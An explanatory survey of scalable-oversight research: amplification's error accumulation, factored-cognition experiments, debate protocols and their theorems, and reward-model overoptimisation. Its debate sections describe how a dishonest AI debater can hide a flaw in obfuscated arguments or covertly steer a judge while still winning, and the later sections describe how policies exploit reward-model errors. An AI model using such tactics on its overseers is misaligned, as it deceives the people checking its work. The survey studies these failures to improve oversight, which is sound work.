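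### How errors build up

Both methods also assume that a hard task splits into parts that people can judge, perhaps with help, and that no part needs an insight available only to someone who sees the whole. Each round of training must preserve the good behaviour of the team that the new model learned from, and small errors must not grow into large ones as the process repeats.

Suppose a question splits into ten subquestions, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten again, making 1,000 questions at the bottom. If the model gets each one wrong 0.1% of the time, independently, the chance that all 1,000 answers are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The 111 steps that combine the answers can also go wrong, and at the same error rate, the chance that every answer and every combining step is right falls to 33%.

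Checking helps a lot if the checks fail for different reasons than the answers do. The table gives the chance that every bottom-level answer is right under some simple schemes.

| Scheme | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One answer to each question | 37% | 0.005% |
| A check catches and corrects 90% of errors | 90% | 37% |
| Three copies vote, with independent errors | 99.7% | 97% |
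| Three copies vote, but share a tenth of their errors | 90% | 36% |

Voting almost removes the problem if the copies err independently. Copies of one model probably don't, because they have the same training and tend to misread the same question in the same way. Even if they share only a tenth of their errors, voting still misses about that tenth, and extra votes barely help once the other errors are caught.

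A wrong answer to a lowest-level subquestion also matters more in some tasks than in others. One false lemma can invalidate a proof, but a transit budget with 1,000 items is still usable if one of them is wrong. Christiano and colleagues built checks into their shortest-route task. The expert program picked a second candidate to compare with the next stop the model suggested. It tested whether each was connected to the starting point and, if both were, kept the one that seemed closer to the goal. When answers contradicted each other, it returned a question mark instead of a guess.

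Training does not involve running the full tree of 1,000 questions. Each model learns from answers that the previous model helped to build, so errors can also pass from one cycle to the next. In the number-table task, a question at one level needs two correct answers from the level below. If imitation added 1% of errors in each cycle, the error rate could climb from 1% to 3%, 7%, 15% and 31% by the fifth level. Christiano and colleagues found only a slight loss at each level, but their tasks had exact answers that the model could learn almost perfectly. Leike and colleagues considered it an important open question whether errors accumulate in messier tasks. They hoped to limit errors by using groups of agents, or by training agents to look for errors.

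### Experiments with people

*Factored cognition* means solving a hard problem through small, self-contained pieces of work, each done by someone who need not know the rest. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the idea on people. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an early attempt from the autumn of 2018. In it, 103 programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical programming problems, and each received the notes and code of earlier programmers and passed them on. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem. The group spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

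The longest chain involved 41 people and ended with a one-line bug still in its code. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which took more than ten minutes. One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The experiment provides little evidence about what practised teams could do. Most players had no experience of working this way, 15 of the 40 chains had five people or fewer, and Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone.

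Ought (2020) next tried splitting up the evaluation of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim, true or not, with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and never the whole review. A claim passed only if judges found every step likely to be valid.

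The method gave the right verdict on 55% of 49 claims when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they saw one level of evidence and 69% when they saw two. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the results, and separately for each depth. Two other settings gave 59% and 55% with two levels. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so every result was sensitive to how Ought pooled their opinions. With the best setting, 10 of the 11 claims that passed were true, but 14 of the 24 true claims failed, probably because a single doubtful step was enough to reject a claim.

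Some errors arose because the splitting removed context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Other remarks in the review made this clear, such as a mention that one of them was a college graduate, but no short quotation could show it. Ought expected larger trees to help and planned to test them. In a comment on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the researcher Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later results.

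### Summarising novels

OpenAI tried the approach on a much larger scale. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels that averaged over 100,000 words, although the model could read only about 1,500 words at once. A program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the researchers used this data to train the model with the usual RLHF procedure. The people judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so they didn't have to read the book. Without the splitting, each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much.

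People can judge a summary of a novel if they read the novel, so the team could check the result, although doing so was slow. For each of 40 popular books from 2020, two people read the book, wrote a summary, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, ratings that human summaries sometimes received too. On average, though, the model's summaries were far worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

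Wu and colleagues found that summaries of whole books scored lower than those at any single level, because errors from the lower levels carried over into the final text. Training on every level did no better than training on a small part of the tree near the beginning of the book, and their last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. They suspected this was partly because each round of training changed the model's lower-level summaries, so the higher levels received text unlike any they had trained on.

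Missing context caused errors here as well. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the passage alone does not. The model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". The researchers had tried to prevent such errors by supplying summaries of earlier parts of the book. They thought a better way of splitting the text might fix some of them, but perhaps not all. If an author builds up resentment through a hundred small details, each may be too minor to appear in a chapter summary, and the theme is then lost before the summaries are combined.

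Later models can read a whole novel at once, so the technique now matters mainly as a test of oversight. It shows that people can supply useful training signals for a task they never see in full, but not that they could do so where nobody can check the final result.

### Other ways to divide the work

In the book experiment, a fixed rule divided the work. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) notes that divisions designed by people suit tasks with a known process, such as designing, coding and then testing software, but are too rigid to adapt to a particular problem. Language models can now propose the division themselves. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system that turns a large task into a tree of small decisions. The user only picks or ranks options at each decision, and the system applies those preferences to later ones. Users can then steer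 work they don't understand as a whole, but their choices can reveal only what they want from each part, so someone else has to make sure the parts fit together.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the task whole and divides the judging among experts in different fields. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the problem isn't the heart. Each such judgement rules out only one answer, but a model can learn from many of them. This approach is one way to handle tasks that don't split well. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), it is still an open question which tasks can usefully be split.

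Recursive critique also leaves the task whole. One person compares two answers and writes a critique, a second compares two critiques, and a third can compare two of those comparisons. Each level is meant to be easier than the one below, much as a manager finds it easier to assess a report than to redo the work. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this with 32 graduates and 64 questions per task in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, accuracy rose from 66% for people answering alone to 83%, 91% and 94% at successive levels of critique.

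Much of that gain came from the extra work behind each higher-level answer. When Wen and colleagues took a majority vote among people working alone, with about the same total effort, the vote was right 86% of the time. The 94% for higher-level answers is still an improvement over this fairer baseline.

The results were less clear when people judged AI answers and critiques on harder questions. With a large Qwen model, people's accuracy in mathematics rose from 44% unaided to 69% with the model's answers and 70% with its critiques, then fell to 66% at the third level. That drop is three questions out of 64, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that further levels would help. Current models were also notably weak at higher-order critique when they did all the judging themselves.

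### Good parts and a bad whole

An AI system can do every part of a task well and still do the whole task badly. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that has to book a restaurant for a group. It can ask people what they like, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table. If it books every restaurant that anyone mentions and only then looks for one that suits them all, it has used each ability properly but made bookings the group doesn't need.

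Mai and colleagues propose training a powerful model to split tasks into parts simple enough for a human-level AI system to solve and judge. People keep the human-level system up to date with their values. An automatic check tests whether the complete solution is correct, and the powerful model earns reward for passing this check and for favourable judgements of the parts. Nobody judges whether the complete solution is acceptable in other ways, so the plan relies on the powerful model learning from the parts what people want from the whole. To make this more likely, Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how the model may combine parts and having the human-level system judge a summary of the complete solution. Their paper is a roadmap and reports no experiments.

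Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had raised a similar objection to amplification in 2018, and Paul Christiano answered him point by point. Yudkowsky pictured the amplified system as a vast bureaucracy whose members each work for a day and never see the overall plan. He argued that if thousands of kind people each carry out one step of a computer program, their kindness doesn't carry over to the program, because none of them knows what it is doing.

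His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires a good understanding of calculus. He could not see how workers who know arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day would invent it, unless they were carrying out a larger reasoning process they did not understand. They would then have no way to tell whether that process was working towards good or bad ends.

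Christiano replied that he had never claimed that good parts guarantee a good whole. In his view, systems become dangerous when something in them optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat the process. He also thought amplification could handle problems he considered even harder than Yudkowsky's example.

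Yudkowsky argued that the wrong kind of optimisation could enter if the bureaucracy solved problems by trying many ideas and keeping those its members approved of, because a powerful enough search would find ideas that fool them. Christiano agreed that this would mean going "back to square one". He thought they disagreed about whether thinking can be split up without such a search, and he proposed finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and testing them. Ought's experiments and the book summaries provide evidence on whether divided work reaches good answers, but they did not expose team members to a search for ideas that would fool them. Yudkowsky's objection is especially strong for recursive reward modelling, because it trains each new system to win the approval of people and their assistants.

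Yudkowsky found imitation the most promising part of the proposal. A perfect copy of a good person would have no flaws that the person lacked, which ordinary training can't guarantee. For example, a test can easily show that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but not that the program isn't also using the computer's memory to send phone signals. However, he thought that a perfect imitator would have to be more capable than the person it imitated, so developers would need to control a dangerous system before they could begin. A less exact copy that could still pass for human could have any flaw that a human tester would miss.

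Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he didn't rely on it. He planned to have a smarter overseer examine the reasoning inside each new model for harmful side effects, and to use other techniques to find situations where the model was most likely to behave badly. The overseer would come from amplification, so it would only need to be somewhat smarter than the model it examined. He said both tasks were hard, and that a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him his approach was doomed. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce a safe and powerful AI system unless its developers already had one. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real, but thought other approaches to alignment would have to solve them too.

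## What the theory of debate guarantees

In debate, an AI system faces an opponent that is rewarded for exposing the flaws in any argument that would win the judge's approval without deserving it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

Two systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person judges which one gave the most true and useful information. A win for one is a loss for the other. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. Developers would train a model by having it debate copies of itself, and could then use its answers without running debates.

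Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. A debater that switches from Bali to Hawaii loses, because Bali was already a good enough objection to Alaska. The judge therefore follows only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument. If both debaters choose their best replies, that line is evidence about all the others, much as a beginner can watch one game between two Go professionals and learn which is probably stronger.

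An honest debater should win because a false answer has to rest on at least one false step, which the honest debater can point out. Any defence of that step rests on a smaller false step, and so on until the dispute is about something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they regarded whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

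### Halving a disagreement

Suppose a debater gives a false result for a calculation of a million steps, and the judge can check any one step but not all of them. The debater must state what the calculation had reached after 500,000 steps. Because the final result is false, at least one half contains an error, and the opponent names a half that does. The debater then states the result at the midpoint of that half, and the process repeats. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, and 2^20 is slightly more than a million, so after about 20 rounds the debaters disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. A debater with the true result can give the true value at every midpoint, which leaves the opponent no error to name.

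Counting works the same way. To defend a count of the prime numbers below a billion, a debater says how many lie in each half of the range. The dispute narrows until the judge only has to do some addition and test whether one number is prime.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to work out how far this method could go. They replaced the judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If a system offers an answer with evidence and the judge only checks it, the two can answer questions in NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as very large sudokus. Irving and colleagues compared this arrangement with ordinary RLHF.

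In a debate with one statement from each side, the judge H should accept an answer to question q if

there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A machine with 300 bits of memory can pass through 2^300 different states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but halving that calculation 300 times reduces it to one step.

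The theorem requires debaters that always play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offered it only as an analogy. Debate can also fail when each step of a simulation involves a random event, because a dishonest debater can choose outcomes that are each plausible but almost never occur together, and no single step will look wrong.

In theory, iterated amplification can also solve any problem in PSPACE, by splitting questions into subquestions to a polynomial depth. But in its simplest form, a person, or a model that imitates a person, has to think of the right subquestions. In debate, the opponent looks for the weak point in an argument, so debate can work even when no human could find that point.

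In a small experiment in the 2018 paper, debate improved the judge's accuracy more when the dishonest debater had to stick to one claim. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance, and to 74.4% if it could change its claim during the game.

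### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters often made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers' remedy was cross-examination. For AI debaters, this means saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit whichever part of the argument is now in dispute. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself.

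They had no solution to a problem they called *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 1,000 claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is wrong, but it has to choose a claim to attack. If it picks one at random, it finds the false claim 0.1% of the time. Otherwise the judge sees a sound claim and a failed objection. Even 100 checks would find the false claim only 10% of the time.

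If the judge instead rejected any long argument that the opponent said had a flaw somewhere, a dishonest opponent could defeat sound arguments the same way, since honest arguments are often long too. In the million-step calculation, the honest debater could name the faulty half because it could redo the calculation, but a debater with limited computing power may not be able to do that.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without information about the factors that nobody knows how to compute. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this argument, because finding factors is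 obviously harder than testing for primes.

For every physics question they studied in their debates, they believed a dishonest debater could build an argument that a judge could not tell from an honest one. The debater finds a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent claims are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument therefore almost certainly contains a false claim, but the debater doesn't know where it is.

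They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. Debate then reaches only the complexity class MA, which contains problems with short proofs that can be checked quickly using some randomness. They thought amplification probably had the same limitation. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and the split can look just like a good one until someone checks every part.

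### Writing the argument out in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring one debater to write out its whole argument. The opponent points to one alleged mistake, and a person checks only that. If the argument contains 1,000 claims, an honest opponent can examine them all by predicting what a person would say about each. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and the judge's work does not grow with the length of the argument. The honest side keeps its advantage even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

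One example is a long legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Lawyers could not read every contract that a model writes during training. With debate, a human rater would see only a few sentences from each contract, however long it was. The debaters would use their own knowledge of human judgement for the rest, so developers would pay raters only to check those few sentences.

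People don't always agree, so the protocol can also work with probabilities. Suppose a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study as flawed. It also has to estimate what share of people would agree, say 75%. If the opponent objects, the judge puts the question to many raters, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

Tiny errors in these estimates could add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that if no judgement's probability shifts by more than ε, the conclusion's probability shifts by less than K × ε, where K is a number fixed in advance. The judge's work grows with the square of K but not with the length of the argument. Still, with K equal to 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million human answers to the one disputed question. Its constants were chosen to make the proof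 work, and a practical version would have to accept much weaker guarantees.

A more basic limitation is that the debater must be able to write a complete argument that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful systems may reach conclusions for which no such argument of manageable length exists. For a large software system, the debater would have to explain why every piece of code works before anyone questioned any of it. With halving, the debaters only had to spell out the part in dispute.

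### Betting on where the flaw is

Prover–estimator debate is designed to keep that saving without bringing back obfuscation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrected an error in the main theorem of the first version, which appeared in 2025. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true, but doesn't have to find a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its estimated probability is too high or too low. It splits that subclaim again, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains. The prover's reward depends on how wrong the estimates are, and it earns this reward only if it bet in the right direction.

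In the argument with one false claim among 1,000, the estimator gives every claim a 99.9% chance of being true but gives the conclusion no chance, because it predicts that exactly one claim is false. Whichever claim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points and the prover gains almost nothing. Estimating this way shifts the burden of locating the flaw to the prover, which created it. If the prover hides another flaw in the same way one level down, the expected error shrinks to about one in a million.

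The estimator cannot win just by doubting every claim. If it gives a true claim only a 50% chance, an honest prover can pick that claim, show that it is true and collect a large reward. Rewards also grow from round to round, so a prover that loses points to false estimates early can win back more than it lost when a person settles the final claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average gain from false answers small and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. The estimator adjusts its probabilities until the prover can no longer distinguish them from the truth. But the bound on the computing power it needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so a prover would have to introduce 1,000 claims in small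 groups over several rounds.

A correct argument must also meet a condition. The prover must know the answer to every subclaim, and small doubts about the subclaims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most did. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a proof needs all of its 1,000 lemmas, a 0.1% doubt about each could make the whole proof worthless, so ρ is 1,000. To protect the judge from false arguments, the protocol rejects arguments that are too sensitive, even when they are correct.

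*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The opponent can either win by showing that the argument is too sensitive or dispute a subclaim picked at random, with more important subclaims more likely to be picked. If a debater says that two thirds of the papers agree when at most half do, at least a quarter of the papers it cites must be false or misdescribed, so one random pick finds a lie at least 25% of the time.

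The table applies this to arguments in which each claim rests on 99 papers or other subclaims, each subclaim rests on 99 more, and so on for three levels.

| What each claim needs | ρ | Guaranteed chance that one debate ends at a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 66 of 99 said to agree | about 4 | 1 in 64 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 said to agree | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

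In the first case, 300 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would catch a false conclusion about 99% of the time. Checking everything would take almost a million judgements. In the last case, debate does no better than picking one of the 970,299 lowest-level claims at random to check.

Honesty is the best strategy for both sides in this protocol on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. Prover–estimator debate guarantees only a good average over many questions, and its estimator has to adapt to the prover it faces. This protocol's more stable incentives should make training easier.

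Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only people's verdicts and no information about how they arise. Finding a flaw takes on the order of ρ^d queries, where d is the number of levels. Barnes and Christiano's problem therefore remains for arguments that need every one of many parts to be true and have no sturdier alternative. Many mathematical proofs and engineering designs are like this, though a designer can add tests and safety margins to make a design less sensitive.

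One way past this limit is to assume more about human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent and has a single system prove its answer to the judge. Earlier work relied on competing debaters because standard theorems about such proofs fail when the calculation includes black-box human judgements. According to Li and colleagues, single-system proofs can still work if the conclusion survives a small share of wrong judgements, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Human judgements are unlikely to follow such a pattern.

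### How little the judge has to read

If the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge makes no errors, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers yes-or-no questions that a circuit of s simple gates can answer, where each gate combines two inputs into one output. For any such question, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, the zeros and ones in which the debaters write.

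One debater writes down the output of every gate in the circuit, and the other gives the number of a gate whose output it disputes. In a circuit with a million gates, that number takes 20 bits. The judge reads it, then the gate's stated output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits, less than three typed characters. With a billion gates, the judge would read 33 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that if an answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. They then showed that reading a logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, because the debaters can write out the judge's calculation and argue about that too.

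A bit in these theorems is the output of a gate that the judge fully understands, while a human judge may need hours to understand one disputed sentence. The result means that the volume of a system's work need not overwhelm its supervisors. It doesn't limit how hard the decisive question can be, and it requires a debater that can find the right gate to dispute.

### Learning what the judge accepts

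Most debate theorems prove that a winning honest strategy exists, and some also show that honesty is the best choice for both sides. Training still has to find that strategy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters that don't initially know which arguments the judge accepts. In each round, the debaters receive a new question, propose an answer and debate it, and then learn the judge's verdict but not the correct answer.

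Suppose the best learner can guarantee at most d wrong answers when the judge is faultless. Lechner and colleagues proved that for every d above 1, there are problems in which k misjudged rounds force any learner to make on the order of d × k mistakes. If d is 10, five misjudged debates could lead to something like 50 wrong answers.

If a learner is shown answers and 1% of them are wrong, its own error rate eventually falls to about 1%. With debate, the learner's error rate could stay several times higher than the judge's, however long training continues. Lechner and colleagues constructed their problems to show that this can happen, so the result describes the worst case and is not an estimate for real training.

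They also found problems that opposing debaters can never learn but cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperating debater raises objections to help reach the truth, even when those objections don't help it win. This result is a weak argument for removing the competition, because their cooperating debaters both want the right answer, and debate is for cases where developers cannot assume that.

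Lechner and colleagues' broader objection is that the complexity theorems assume an AI system's advantage over people is computing power. But physics probably prevents any machine, however intelligent, from efficiently solving the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones. When AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein model, appears to solve such a problem, it has probably learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. An AI system's main advantage may therefore be that it has learned facts people have not.

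Learned facts are harder to debate than calculations. Suppose a model has processed ten million medical scans and detects a tumour from a texture that no doctor has ever described. There may be no chain of small steps from the scan to the diagnosis, so an opponent who doubts it has no false step to point to. The debaters could argue about the model's record on past scans, but this only helps where someone later found out whether its diagnoses were right. Barnes and Christiano drew a similar distinction between knowledge from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge from patterns in data. They noted that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson, and thought supervising such knowledge would require ways to trust what a model generalises from its data.

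### True evidence, chosen strategically

A debate that reaches the right verdict can still influence the judge in other ways. Suppose a city asks whether a bridge is safe, and it is. A debater could argue this from load tests or from the excellent record of the firm that built it. Both arguments are true and would win, but the second may also help the firm win the next contract. The opponent has no reason to object, because nothing the debater said was false.

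Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed this freedom in the doubly-efficient protocol. A debater must estimate probabilities, and the judge accepts any estimate within a margin, which is about a sixth of a percentage point when K equals 1. A debater that should report 75% can go slightly above or below it and use the direction to convey information about a question that nobody asked. Each deviation conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while the debater still wins and the verdict stays correct.

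Holland and colleagues measured the information available to the judge, but did not examine whether a person would notice it or change her mind because of it. For the kind of persuasion in the bridge example, their result is more an analogy than a proof. They propose checking for deviations in the same direction over many rounds. This limits the strategy they studied but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't stop a debater from choosing among true arguments.

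### The judge in the theorems

Every theorem that includes human judgement must define a correct verdict. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate use human judgements as that definition. The proofs then guarantee that a debate reaches the verdict people would have reached by checking everything, but that verdict is only as good as their checks.

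A judge who is almost always right may not be good enough, because a dishonest debater chooses where to put its error. Suppose she misjudges 1% of the steps in the million-step calculation. If the debate ended at a random step, she would be wrong 1% of the time. But there are 10,000 steps at which she would approve an error, and the debater wins if it can predict even one of them. Policies trained on a reward model exploit its rare overestimates in much the same way.

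The doubly-efficient protocol tolerates random disagreement among raters but, like RLHF, cannot correct a misconception that most of them share. "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" leaves open whether debate can work when the judge is reliably wrong about some questions.

Irving and colleagues were particularly worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If a judge already believes a false opening statement, the refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They suggested taking majority votes among judges, training them, and giving more weight to those who prove to be good at judging. They expected that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities would limit debate, and they left the question of whether people reach that level to experiments.

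Zhang and colleagues account for human error in a setting where an AI system defends its answer and a person makes a series of checks. They can limit the chance that the person accepts a false claim, whatever the system does, but only if someone can say in advance how often each kind of check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Extra checks make false acceptance less likely, but they also give a true claim more chances to be rejected. If each round has a 98% chance that the system answers adequately and the person checks correctly, a true claim passes ten rounds 82% of the time and fifty rounds 36% of the time.

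## Model experiments on learned rewards and weak supervisors

To measure how far a policy goes wrong by training on a learned reward, researchers must compare that reward with the true one. If the raters were human, researchers would have to pay for new judgements after every round of training. Many experiments therefore use an AI model as the rater and define its preferences as correct, so researchers can score any output, however much training has changed the policy. In other experiments, a small model supervises a larger one on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

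### Optimising a fixed reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the rater. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against one small reward model at a time and used the large model's score as the true reward.

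They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model as it is, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The alternative was ordinary reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty. With both methods, the true reward rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimization*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the true reward R well:

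best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how much the reward model's errors lower it. The table shows an invented best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.1. The starting model's average reward is 0.

| d | Answers drawn per prompt | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.6 |
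| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7 × 10^43 | 0 |

The true reward rises to a peak of 2.5, then falls back to its starting value when d reaches 10. A d that high would require more answers than anyone could sample, so this curve only illustrates the shape. Gao and colleagues drew up to 60,000 answers per prompt, which gives a d of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula after seeing results for at most 1,000 answers, so its fit beyond 1,000 was a prediction.

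Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling does, because each step changes a policy that earlier steps have already changed. Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve the true reward and to damage it, so the same divergence can mean different amounts of optimisation. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the small reward model's score but not the true reward, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. On this evidence, the penalty limits how far a policy moves into the region where the reward model is wrong, but doesn't otherwise help it avoid the reward model's errors.

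Simple random noise in the scores cannot explain why the true reward falls. Suppose a score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. Half of any gain in the score is then noise, so answers that score 2 points higher are on average 1 point better, and choosing higher scores would always help. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution, or that some other mechanism is involved. The theorems on heavy-tailed errors describe one way this can happen.

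Larger reward models and more data both led to a higher true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times didn't. The researchers expected a policy with 6 billion parameters to exploit the reward model sooner than the usual one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring, although two policy sizes provide little evidence about systems far more capable than either.

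The rater was larger than most of the policies, like an expert marking a novice's work, and it never misjudged an answer because the experiments defined its judgement as correct. The experiments therefore isolate the errors that a reward model makes when it learns from limited data. People supervising a superhuman system would also make errors, and an experiment of this kind would count those errors as part of the true reward. The measured reward could then keep rising while the real quality of the work fell.

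Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimization and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results for these methods, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

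### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

gain in true reward ∝ √min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Raising K helps until K reaches roughly log M, after which further gains require more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

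The reason is that optimising a reward is like picking the best item from a random pool. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 items is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. More comparisons let a developer choose from a larger pool, but each new item is less likely to beat the best one so far. The formula also implies that ten times as many comparisons can support more optimisation, with K higher by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). For best-of-n sampling, that means drawing ten times as many answers.

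Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter rater, up to 300,000 comparisons, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted significantly better than linear or square-root growth in the amount of data.

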